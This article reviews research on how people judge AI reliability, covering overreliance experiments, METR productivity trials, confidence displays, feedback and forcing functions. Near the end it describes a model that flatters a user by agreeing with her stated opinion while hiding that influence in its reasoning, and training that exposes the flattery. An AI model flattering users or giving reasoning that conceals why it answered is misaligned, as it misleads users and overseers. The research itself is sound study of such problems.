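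In the first two experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36 and 44 percent of the questions, while those who could ask the AI declined to answer 6 and 3 percent. The other three experiments also tested the effect of payment. Some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know".

| | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Right without AI | Right with AI |
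|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Advice on request, payment explained once** | | | | |
| Unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| **Advice on request, payment repeated at each question** | | | | |
| Unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Paid | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| **Advice always shown** | | | | |
| Unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Paid | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Across the unpaid groups in these three experiments, accuracy was 27.5 percent without AI and 9.2 percent with it. The researchers assigned people to groups at random, so those with AI would otherwise have got about as many answers right as those without. They held firm on at most about a third of those right answers, which means the AI replaced correct answers as well as filling gaps in people's knowledge.

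One experiment asked people to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Without AI or payment, average confidence was 29.6, close to the 28 percent of answers people got right. With AI, average confidence was 75.9, but people got only 10 percent right. The scale didn't ask for a probability, but 75.9 is too high for 10 percent accuracy however the scale is interpreted.

Payment made people ask for advice less often (4.9 times instead of 5.4 in one experiment, and 4.5 instead of 5.3 in another) and raised the accuracy of people with AI by 5 to 7 points. In two of the three experiments, it also made them decline more often. But payment didn't come close to undoing the effect of the AI. In the experiment where the payment was explained once, the averages imply that people with AI lost about 38 cents over the six questions, and people without it about 8 cents.

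When an AI's advice is deliberately wrong, every answer people take from it is an error, so researchers can see how far people will follow a misleading AI. But they can't see whether people distinguish good advice from bad, since there is no good advice to accept. They also can't conclude that following AI is a bad policy in general. If a model were right on 80 percent of such questions, people who behaved the same way would get nearly 80 percent right, and taking its answer instead of saying "I don't know" would be an improvement.

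The participants may have had reason to expect good answers. They didn't know which model they were using, and when Marcoccia and colleagues tried the questions on three stronger models, these were often right on all but the hardest one. Someone used to such models could sensibly expect a good answer about a film. Giving up an answer one already knows is harder to defend. The researchers say that it is still untested whether "I don't know" becomes as rare when the AI is usually right.

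### Checking a model that is usually right

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied a more ordinary case in *Confirmation bias*, a model that is right three times in four. The paper is about scalable oversight, research into how people can check AI systems that know more than they do. They told participants that the model was usually but not always right, and asked them for probabilities as well as answers.

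In one experiment, 192 people each answered four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They gave a probability, chatted with an early GPT-3.5 model for as long as they liked, then gave a second probability. The researchers picked the questions so that the model, when asked directly, answered exactly three of each person's four correctly.

On average, the probability that people gave to the model's answer rose from 53 to 81 percent. The model was right 75 percent of the time, so most of this rise was justified. People's own accuracy rose from about 55 to 71 percent, but they would have reached 75 percent by always copying the model. Like the woman with her 100 questions, they had a reasonable overall estimate of the model's reliability but too little idea of where its errors were.

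Participants did have some idea of when the model was wrong, since they moved less towards its answer in those cases. The average shift would take someone from 50 percent to 82 percent when the model was right, and to 69 percent when it was wrong. Participants also answered correctly on 72 of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model argued for the right answer during the chat, so people may have simply followed it. But in 40, they noticed contradictions in what it said, worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways, or both. This is good evidence that a conversation can expose errors, at least with a model of that generation, though users would find fewer contradictions in a model that was consistently wrong.

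Half of the participants had first read the model's arguments for both options. They moved less towards its answer than the others and answered more accurately when it was wrong, but their overall accuracy was not significantly higher.

The other experiment replaced the chat with research. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers gave a probability, read an answer from GPT-4, gave another probability, and then spent about 20 minutes searching the web without using AI. They were more confident in GPT-4's answer after the research than before, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor information that supports what people already believe. A wrong answer usually contains some true statements, and confirming each one may make the conclusion seem more likely to be right.

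That explanation is plausible, but hard questions could produce the same result. If a subtle exception in contract law misled GPT-4, the first few pages of a web search might also mislead an unbiased reader. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to look only at the questions GPT-4 got wrong and compare people who had seen its answers with people who hadn't. Ten people did the research without any AI answer and got 73 percent right overall, compared with 73 and 74 percent in the two main groups. Two of the ten did better than all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, and two did worse than nearly all of them, so the average of such a small group is not very informative.

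### Paying to use a tool that makes mistakes

A bid can measure reliance more finely than a choice to accept or reject an answer. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written descriptions. The tool failed one, three or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones.

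Participants then bid to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. A computer picked a random price for each task, and anyone who bid at least that much paid the price, not their bid, and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding exactly what using the tool is worth to them. A person who cares only about expected money and thinks she has a 60 percent chance of success should bid 30 cents.

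People bid an average of 27 cents after seeing one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Interpreted the same way, these bids imply expected success rates of 54, 48 and 42 percent, although the tool had just succeeded on 90, 70 and 50 percent of the examples. People bid less after seeing more errors, but the success rate they expected fell much less than the one they had observed.

Participants may have bid low for reasons other than underestimating the tool. Someone else had written the descriptions in the examples, but now participants had to write their own. They may have doubted their writing, disliked the effort or been reluctant to gamble. It is also sensible not to change one's mind completely after ten examples. Even a measure with real money at stake reflects several things besides people's estimates of reliability.

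Anthis and colleagues expected errors on easy diagrams to put people off more than errors on hard ones, as errors on easy problems did in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments. Bids averaged 23 cents after easy errors and 25 after hard ones, a difference that could be chance (p = .161). But the data are also compatible with a difference of 3 or 4 cents, as large as the effect of two extra errors, so the experiment doesn't rule out the expected effect. Easy errors did lower ratings of how useful AI is more than hard ones did (p = .036), so people may think less of a tool that makes errors on easy tasks and still pay almost as much to use it.

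### Trusting an adviser without acting differently

The mismatch between ratings and actions was clearer in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), a study of donations. People decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision first with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. The analysis covered 572 people, including the human advisers.

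People rated the AI adviser 0.92 standard deviations more trustworthy than the human one, and found its advice more convincing by nearly as much. But average donations were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

The advice may explain this. When advisers named an amount, the AI suggested £36.70 on average and the humans £35.90. Someone who trusts one adviser more has no reason to act differently if both recommend the same thing. The AI also endorsed what people were already inclined to do in 87 percent of the conversations, compared with 47 percent for human advisers, and a person can follow such advice without changing her plans.

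The finding of no difference is less certain than the gap in ratings. The data are compatible with AI advice lowering donations by about £10 compared with no advice, or raising them by about £1. Because there is no correct amount to donate, the study can't show whether anyone relied too much on the AI. It does show that a large difference in trust doesn't always produce a visible difference in behavior.

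People's own reports of how much they rely on an AI are also a rough guide to their behavior. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), these reports had a correlation of 0.425 with following the AI's recommendations, so they explained about 18 percent of the variation in that behavior.

### A wrong estimate or saved effort

A person who accepts a wrong answer may have thought the model more reliable than it is. Or she may have known its error rate quite well and decided that checking wasn't worth the trouble. If checking always reveals an error, it pays when:

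(1 − p) × cost of an error > cost of checking

Here p is her estimate of the chance that the answer is right. Suppose checking takes time that she values at $2. If a bad recipe would waste $10 of food, she should check only if p is below 80 percent. If a wrong answer about her deposit would cost her $1,000, she should check unless p is above 99.8 percent.

If the model is right 90 percent of the time on both subjects, she can reasonably cook without checking, though one dinner in ten will go wrong. If she also doesn't check the answer about her deposit, she probably overestimates the model's reliability or hasn't considered the consequences of an error. Not checking is therefore much stronger evidence about her estimate when errors are serious and checking is easy.

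Experimental evidence suggests that people make this trade-off. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) reports five experiments in which 731 people had to find the right exit from a maze with an AI's help. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the AI's explanation was easier to check, and also when a correct solution paid more. Higher pay gives people no information about how often the AI is right, so a mistaken estimate of its reliability can't be the whole reason for the overreliance. The same argument applies to the film questions, where payment reduced people's use of the advice.

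Sometimes checking an answer takes as much work as doing the task. *In Search of Verifiability* gives the example of a path drawn through a maze. The path quickly proves that an exit can be reached, but a path to one of three exits does little to prove which is nearest. When a user accepts such an answer, the only alternative that takes less work than doing the task may be to ignore the answer.

People may also overestimate how much time and effort AI saves them on simple tasks, partly because they misjudge how hard the tasks would be without it (*The efficiency-gain illusion*, 2026). Someone could therefore know exactly how often a model is right and still use it when they would be better off without it.

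Researchers can separate these causes by asking people how likely the AI's answer is to be right before they decide whether to check it. Suppose a model is right 70 percent of the time. A user who says 95 percent and accepts its answer has overestimated it, but one who says 70 percent and still accepts has an accurate estimate and is accepting because of the stakes, the effort of checking or the lack of a better option. This second user should check more when an error would do more harm, even though her estimate stays the same. Marcoccia and colleagues varied the stakes, but neither they nor He and colleagues, in the loan study, asked people how often they expected the AI to be right.

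## Testing whether long use improves estimates

After a year, the woman will have seen thousands of the model's answers, compared with only a handful in ten minutes of chat. Those answers can correct her estimate of its reliability only if she finds out which ones were wrong.

### What learning from experience requires

To learn how often a model is right, a user has to find out fairly soon how its answers turned out, notice the bad ones and keep using the same model. The topics of the woman's first chat differ a lot in how soon, if ever, she will find out. She will know by the end of the evening whether the recipe worked. She may not test the answer about her deposit until she moves out, and even if her landlord then refuses to return it, the answer may have been correct. A faulty spreadsheet formula can produce plausible totals for years. Nothing that happens to her will show whether the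 model was right about the First World War.

Jones and colleagues describe similar obstacles. The results of financial or career advice come late and depend on many other things, and some historical and political questions never get a decisive answer. So the woman will get most of her feedback from cooking, and she may apply a well-founded opinion of the model's recipes to its legal advice.

Jones and colleagues found that people's reliance on an assistant followed its accuracy only when they saw the correct answers. When students who got this feedback disagreed with an assistant that was always wrong, they came to agree with it 56 percent of the time in the first conversation and 35 percent in the fourth. For an assistant that was always right, the figure rose from 80 to 95 percent. Students who got no feedback showed no such trend.

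The students' ratings suggest that they had learned slightly more than their reliance on the assistant showed. When asked on a seven-point scale how often the assistant had been wrong, students without feedback gave 3.0 to the one that was always right and 4.0 to both the one that was wrong half the time and the one that was always wrong. With feedback, the three ratings were 3.0, 4.6 and 5.6. Students without feedback therefore had some sense that an assistant was making mistakes but couldn't tell occasional errors from constant ones. Because all five conversations took place in a single session, these results are only weak evidence of what months of use without feedback would do.

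### Software developers and the time AI saves

Professionals who use AI at work get some feedback every day, because they can see whether the job is done. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested whether such people know how much time AI saves them. The researchers, who work at METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, recruited 16 developers. The developers brought 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years.

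Before each task, the developer forecast how long it would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed. Those who could use it mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude models from early 2025. The researchers calculated the effect as:

Effect of AI = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

The researchers also adjusted for how hard the developers had expected each task to be. The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24 percent, and after the study they estimated that it had cut their time by 20 percent. The measured effect was a 19 percent increase. Their forecast was therefore off by 43 percentage points, and their estimate after the study was still off by 39. Outside experts did no better, with economists predicting a 39 percent saving and machine learning researchers 38 percent.

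The developers could tell long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times when AI was allowed and 0.59 when it wasn't. But they were wrong about how AI affected the time tasks took.

Experience didn't correct them because a developer does each task only once. If a task takes two hours with AI, she never learns that it would have taken an hour and forty minutes without. She could compare her average times with and without AI, but tasks vary so much that she would need a great many of them. Even with 246 timed tasks, the data were compatible with a slowdown of anywhere from 2 to 39 percent. Each developer did about 15, far too few to notice an effect of this size by feel.

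The developers were estimating how useful AI was, which is different from how often it was right. They accepted less than 44 percent of the code it generated, and most reported making major changes to clean it up, so they clearly knew it made mistakes. The time saved also depends on how long it takes to write prompts, wait for the output and repair it. The trial is therefore good evidence that a mistaken belief about AI can persist despite experience, but weak evidence about reliability estimates.

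### What METR found later

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) published the results in February:

| | Measured effect of AI on time | Range compatible with the data |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

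Both later estimates suggest that AI saved time, but neither rules out no effect. METR considers them unreliable and probably too small, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common.

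Developers who always use AI also stop collecting the evidence they need to check their beliefs. A developer who never does a task by hand has nothing recent to compare the AI's speed with. She may be right that it saves time, but more months of use will do little to test that belief.

The newer results don't show that developers have become better judges. If AI now saves the returning developers 18 percent of their time, a developer who has believed since early 2025 that it saves 20 percent is now almost right without having learned anything. To show that developers have learned, METR would need to compare their current estimates with the current effect, preferably including some tasks on which AI still slows people down.

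In May, METR (2026) reported a survey about the value of people's work rather than its speed. Respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR suspects that they were thinking of the earlier gap between perceived and measured productivity. If so, reading about a measurement lowered their estimates more than using the tools had. But METR's staff may differ from the other respondents in other ways, and nobody knows which group was more accurate.

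### The efficiency-gain illusion

Small tasks should be easier to learn from, because a person can do several in a few minutes and has a good idea of how long they take by hand. The three studies in *The efficiency-gain illusion* gave 2,691 people tasks such as adding 27 and 56, finding a spelling mistake or writing a thank-you note, with a chatbot running GPT-4o available for help.

In the first study, people said they would use AI 33 percent of the time, while others who did the tasks used it 47 percent of the time. For the easier tasks, the figures were 20 and 38 percent. The researchers conclude that people underestimate their own use, but the first group was asked how they would *prefer* to do the task, which is not quite a prediction. The second group also had a chatbot below the answer box, and a single prompt typed out of curiosity counted as using it. Since the two figures come from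 different samples, the study can't show that any one person misjudged her own use.

The second study is stronger. One group predicted how long the tasks would take, and another group did them with or without AI, by random assignment.

| | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| With AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Time saved | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

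People judged their own speed well but expected AI to be twice as fast as it was. The actual time saving could be due to chance, and on the easier tasks AI made people 10 seconds slower. Participants needed 48.7 seconds on average just to write the prompt, so a more capable model wouldn't have helped much. People also expected AI to save more mental effort than it did (0.90 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.62), this time because they overestimated how tiring the tasks would be without it.

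Using AI should quickly correct this mistake about time, because it shows people how long a task takes with AI, which is the information they lack. The third study tested this with 592 people. Some had to do two tasks with AI, others did two by themselves, and a control group filled in a personality questionnaire. Everyone then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use AI. Those who had started with AI chose it for 44.5 percent of these tasks, compared with 27.7 percent for those who had worked alone. Working alone didn't reduce later use compared with the control group, so the difference seems to come from having used AI.

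The people who had started with AI were also less likely to agree that the easy tasks were faster to do alone. If the averages from the second study apply to them, using AI had made their beliefs less accurate. However, participants in general still agreed, correctly, that working alone was faster. They also answered after choosing how to do the last two tasks, and those who had just used AI may have wanted to justify that choice. The researchers acknowledge that the higher use may just reflect habit, and a carryover from two tasks to the next two doesn't show what happens over months.

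### Experienced users and users followed over time

The simplest way to study long use is to compare experienced users with new ones. He, Shorrer and Xia did this and found that experience did not clearly help people predict GPT-4o's choices. Becker and colleagues made a similar comparison for speed. Only 44 percent of their developers had used Cursor before, and AI tools slowed these developers about as much as the others.

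Comparing new users with experienced ones can mislead because people who dislike a tool stop using it. Suppose a model is right 75 percent of the time. Half of its new users think it is right 90 percent of the time and half think 60 percent, so their average estimate is correct. If the users with the lower estimate leave within a year, the average among experienced users will be 90 percent. Experience will seem to have made people overconfident, although no one's estimate has changed.

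Following the same people avoids this problem as long as they stay in the study. Becker and colleagues tracked the same developers as they worked, and saw no clear improvement in speed over the first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor. The survey's respondents, however, gave their figure for March 2025 from memory a year later, so it can't show what they believed at the time.

Hümmer, Durner and colleagues surveyed students and staff at a German university three times over about six months (*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, 2026). The share who used AI daily rose from 52.4 to 95.7 percent. Each time, participants also worked on four mathematical problems and could use ChatGPT. Accuracy was 95.2 percent on the simplest problem and 47.8 percent on the hardest. On the hardest problem, the share who believed their solution was correct was 34.6 percentage points higher than the share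 who were right.

The study is weak evidence that heavy users badly overrate their work, and it can't show whether anyone's judgment improved or got worse. The surveys had 21, 36 and 23 participants, and people left and joined between them, so the rise in daily use may partly reflect who answered. Only participants who had used ChatGPT on a problem rated whether the solution was correct, while accuracy was calculated from the submitted answers, so the two figures may describe different people. The accuracy figures may also come from different surveys, because 95.2 percent is possible with a group of 21 but not 23, and 47.8 percent is possible with 23 but not 21. Hümmer and colleagues call the work a pilot and ran no significance tests.

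Long-term studies of trust are also scarce. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) questioned people only once and calls for studies that follow people through repeated use, software updates and training.

### AI literacy and judging one's own work

AI literacy means knowing how AI systems work and how to use them well. It could make people better judges of work they have done with AI, or it could mainly make them feel like better judges. Hümmer and colleagues think their participants had above-average AI literacy, but their study had no less literate group for comparison. Becker and colleagues gave all their developers basic training in Cursor, so they couldn't compare trained developers with untrained ones. Still, the developers' mistaken estimates show that technical skill and basic training aren't enough to prevent a large error about the tool's usefulness.

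People's descriptions of their habits are a poor substitute for a test. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, some participants said they checked everything a model wrote, yet accepted its summaries uncritically. These participants would score high on a literacy questionnaire that asks people how carefully they check.

Researchers could run a better test by randomly assigning half of the participants to a course, then having everyone solve twenty problems with AI and say how likely each answer is to be right. If both groups got 13 right, but the untrained group expected 17 and the trained group expected 14, the course would have improved calibration. The estimates for individual answers would show whether it had also improved discrimination.

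### When the model changes

Even a user who gets good feedback may learn too slowly. To estimate a 70 percent success rate to within 10 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence, she needs about 81 answers whose outcomes she knows:

Answers needed = 1.96² × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.1² ≈ 81

If she asks five questions a day and finds out how one in ten turned out, that takes more than five months. Separate estimates for cooking and tenancy law would take longer still. By then the developer may have replaced the model. The assistant in the experiments with students, for example, ran on GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn.

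The pace of improvement makes this worse. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In January, METR (2026) reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks. At the November pace, the horizon would nearly triple in the roughly five months the woman needs for her 81 answers.

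These figures come largely from software tasks, and a model that can work on its own for longer isn't necessarily more accurate about rental deposits. But the estimates of people who use AI for demanding work can go out of date quickly. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model. Those who worked with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with the older Claude Opus 4.6. The pilot had no group without AI, so it doesn't measure how much time either model saves, but it suggests that a researcher who had learned exactly what she could get done with the older model would plan badly with the newer one.

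If models improve, an outdated estimate of reliability will usually be too low, whereas fluent answers encourage estimates that are too high. These errors can cancel out, so a user whose estimate is right on average may still be relying on old knowledge of which tasks go wrong. She may keep checking sums that the new model always gets right and overlook a kind of mistake that the old model never made.

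Researchers who follow users over time therefore have to measure the model's accuracy again at every stage. If the woman estimates it at 70 percent in both January and July, while the actual figure rises from 70 to 85 percent, her error grows from 0 to 15 points. A researcher who tested the model only in January would wrongly record her July estimate as correct.

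## Choosing changes that make estimates more accurate

Suppose the woman gives the model an 85 percent chance of answering each of twenty questions correctly, and it gets 14 right. If a warning that AI makes mistakes lowers all her estimates to 70 percent, her Brier score improves from 0.233 to 0.210, but she still can't tell which answers to check. If another change keeps her estimates at 85 percent for the 14 right answers and lowers them to 55 percent for the 6 wrong ones, her score improves to 0.107. The warning lowers her average estimate more, so a researcher who only wanted people to trust the model less would choose it, even though it improves her accuracy less.

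Which change will help depends on why a user's estimates are wrong. She may not know the model's confidence in its answers, or may never find out which answers were wrong. She may also read too quickly to notice problems, or believe an explanation that leaves out the main factors behind the answer.

### Showing how sure the model is

A chatbot can show its confidence as a label, a number or a phrase such as "I'm not sure". Users can read this in almost no time, and it can help them tell right answers from wrong ones if the model is less confident when it is wrong. Steyvers and colleagues found signs of this benefit when the wording matched the model's internal probabilities. But models don't reliably produce such wording on their own. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a study in which models' stated confidence averaged 94 percent, regardless of how good their explanations were.

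People may also misunderstand a confidence percentage. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with eight chatbot users aged 16 to 29 about ways of showing confidence. Some took a percentage to mean the chance that the response was correct, while others took it to mean the share of the response that was accurate or came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Someone who reads "85 percent" that way will check less than someone who expects 15 such answers in 100 to be wrong.

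The researchers also surveyed 1,000 Americans who used AI at least once a month. For health advice, 79 percent considered it important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident, compared with 42 percent for role-play and games. Only 39 people never checked a chatbot's responses, and 14 always did. Those who checked mostly searched online or looked at the chatbot's sources, and seldom asked it how confident it was.

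In the experiment, 5,151 people each saw a screenshot of one question and a chatbot's answer, which was right or wrong. The question was about snake plant care, physics or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some people saw only the answer. Others also saw a confidence label, the same label in a speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or source icons with a sentence such as "Plant experts agree on this approach".

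People who saw a high-confidence indicator rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 on average, and those who saw a low-confidence one rated it at 3.62. The same people rated right answers at 3.77 on average and wrong ones at 3.62, so the indicator influenced their ratings about as much as correctness did. Trust was slightly higher with labels (by 0.13 standard deviations) and source icons (by 0.16) than with percentages.

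Warren and colleagues varied the AI's displayed confidence independently of correctness, so wrong answers were as likely as right ones to come with high confidence. These indicators couldn't have helped anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. The experiment shows that people respond to confidence indicators, but not how much accurate ones would help.

More detailed information doesn't necessarily help either. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) had 192 people answer eight hard medical questions using prepared AI answers, half of them wrong. One group saw no information about uncertainty, and the other groups saw it for the whole answer, for each step of the reasoning or for each word.

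| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 52% |
| The whole answer | 77% | 55% |
| Each reasoning step | 82% | 52% |
| Each word | 89% | 57% |

None of the uncertainty displays made people clearly better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. Showing uncertainty for each word made people agree with the AI more often overall. People who saw uncertainty for each step searched the web on 25 percent of questions, compared with 34 percent for those who saw none. The researchers suggest that these people felt able to judge the answer without outside sources.

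The displays may have contained little useful information. The researchers deliberately used the model's uncertainty as it was, without selecting for quality, and models often assign high confidence to wrong answers.

The wording used to express doubt also matters. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers, while "there is an uncertainty, but..." worked less well. A phrase that reduced reliance on right answers just as much would only lower trust in all answers. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested three changes to a model's advice, including a disclaimer and highlighting of uncertain passages, with 400 people. The changes reduced overreliance but generally didn't improve appropriate reliance. According to Warren and colleagues, highlighting also made people reject more correct answers.

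(The displays of internal activity that Karny and colleagues tested did reduce errors, although they also partly revealed the answers.)

### Telling people which answers were wrong

After people in the screenshot experiment had rated the chatbot, Warren and colleagues told them whether its answer was correct and asked them to rate it again. In the new ratings, the type of indicator no longer had a significant effect on trust, while correctness made a difference of 1.9 standard deviations. Among people who had seen a confidence indicator, trust rose by 0.45 points on the five-point scale if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong.

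It makes sense that the indicator's effect disappeared once people knew whether the answer was right, since its purpose was to help them judge that. The indicator could still help with the next answer, because someone who sees "low confidence" beside a wrong answer has some reason to take the chatbot's labels seriously. Over twenty answers with feedback, people might learn how reliable the labels are. The experiment ended after one answer, so it couldn't test this.

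Trust fell three times as much as it rose. A larger fall is reasonable because a failure is more informative than a success when people expect success, though we can't tell from trust ratings how large the fall should be. Suppose the woman's estimate of 70 percent rests on ten answers, seven of them right. One more right answer would raise the proportion to 73 percent, and one more wrong answer would lower it to 64. One answer is weak evidence about a chatbot, so giving people feedback on a varied set of answers would be better.

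In the final conversation of the experiments by Jones and colleagues, a helpful and an unhelpful assistant both argued for a wrong answer to a question the participant had originally answered correctly, with 95 percent confidence on average. People came to side with the helpful assistant more often than with the unhelpful one, but only if they got feedback. This result is less encouraging than it may seem, because siding with either assistant meant accepting a wrong answer.

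So feedback protected people from the assistant that had always been wrong, but made them more vulnerable to the first error from the assistant that had always been right. Averaged over the two assistants, people gave up the right answer 44 percent of the time with feedback and 43 percent without it. Feedback taught them which assistant was usually right, but not how to recognize a bad answer from an assistant with a good record.

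Feedback also can't fully protect people who are unsure of the answer. In the first experiment, the last question was one that the participant had answered with little confidence. Even after learning that the assistant had been wrong four times out of four, participants adopted its answer to that question 61 percent of the time.

Most of the work in providing feedback is finding the correct answers. The woman could ask the model about twenty points of tenancy law and check its answers on an official website, but that might take an evening for this subject alone.

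### Making people think before they accept an answer

Someone who reads too quickly may miss a mistake she could have caught. A cognitive forcing function makes her stop and think. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes one version, in which the user gets the same information as the AI and has to make her own prediction before she sees the AI's answer.

Committing first can improve discrimination because it lets her compare two answers. Suppose she is right on 60 percent of yes-or-no questions, the model is right on 75 percent, and their errors are unrelated. When they agree, the model has an 82 percent chance of being right:

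0.6 × 0.75 / (0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25) ≈ 0.82

When they disagree, its chance is 67 percent:

0.4 × 0.75 / (0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.25) ≈ 0.67

When they disagree, she should still usually accept the model's answer, but those are the answers to check first. If she is only guessing, the model has a 75 percent chance of being right whether or not they agree, so she learns nothing by comparing its answer with hers. Committing to her own answer first should therefore help most with subjects she knows something about.

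The evidence on forcing functions is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that they have reduced people's automatic acceptance of AI advice more reliably than explanations have, at least in one-off decisions. It also cites a study in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three forcing functions failed to reduce the AI's influence on their judgments, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. According to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), the benefits often come with lower usability and user satisfaction.

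Committing to an answer before using an AI assistant isn't enough to keep people from abandoning correct answers. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, all participants answered the questions and rated their confidence before using the assistant, yet many gave up correct answers they had been almost certain of. Every group answered first, so we can't tell whether doing so helped at all.

Like verification buttons and payment for accuracy, sources are a way to encourage careful reading. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 308 people answered eight hard questions with the help of prepared responses from a made-up model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each person saw some answers alone and others with an explanation, clickable sources or both. The last column averages people's accuracy over Theta's right and wrong answers.

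| Shown with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | People's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Without explanations or sources, people agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong than when it was right. The researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers probably seemed more plausible. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers by 6 points and reduced agreement with wrong ones by 10, so they helped people tell the two apart without making them distrust every answer.

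But when Theta was wrong, sources also raised people's confidence in their final answers from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7. So people can get better at judging answers and still become more confident in the mistakes they miss. Some participants wrote that the mere presence of links made a response more credible.

Sources also took time. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, people spent 1.39 minutes on a question with sources and 0.89 without. Of the 308 people, 189 never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, accuracy was 37 percent on questions where people clicked a link and 24 percent where they didn't, but this may be because careful people clicked more. The study's sources were also mostly accurate and relevant, whereas chatbots sometimes cite pages that don't support their claims.

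Contradictions were another clue that an answer was wrong. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and none of the explanations for right answers did. For example, Theta wrote that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million. People agreed with the contradictory responses 69.7 percent of the time and with the consistent wrong ones 83.3 percent of the time. The researchers hadn't assigned the contradictions at random, so those three answers may have been easier to doubt for other reasons. Software that highlighted contradictions could have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones on these questions with little downside for them, but it couldn't have helped with the other nine wrong answers.

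### Training a model to explain what changed its answer

Careful reading won't help if an explanation leaves out the real reason for an answer. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, changed the model itself. They trained models to write step-by-step reasoning from which another language model, the simulator, could predict their answers to changed questions:

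1. The researchers add a cue to a question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X".
2. The model answers the question with the cue and without it.
3. The simulator reads the question with the cue, along with the model's reasoning and answer, and predicts the answer without the cue.
4. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning to make the cue's influence clear. It has ten attempts to produce a version from which the simulator predicts correctly.
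5. Training makes the helpful reasoning more likely and the misleading reasoning less likely.

In one example, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat a donut that her husband was saving, and adds that she thinks the answer is no. Before training, the model agreed with her and gave reasons that didn't mention her opinion. After training, it still answered no, but it wrote that eating the donut would typically count as unacceptable and added, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective". The training made the model's flattery visible without removing it, so a reader would know not to treat the agreement as evidence.

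With cues like these, the method worked well. On one collection of logic problems, the simulator's rate of detecting a cue's influence rose from 12 to 87 percent, with false alarms below 3 percent. Hase and Potts summarize such results with a score that is high only if the simulator does well on both kinds of case:

Score = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers recognized)

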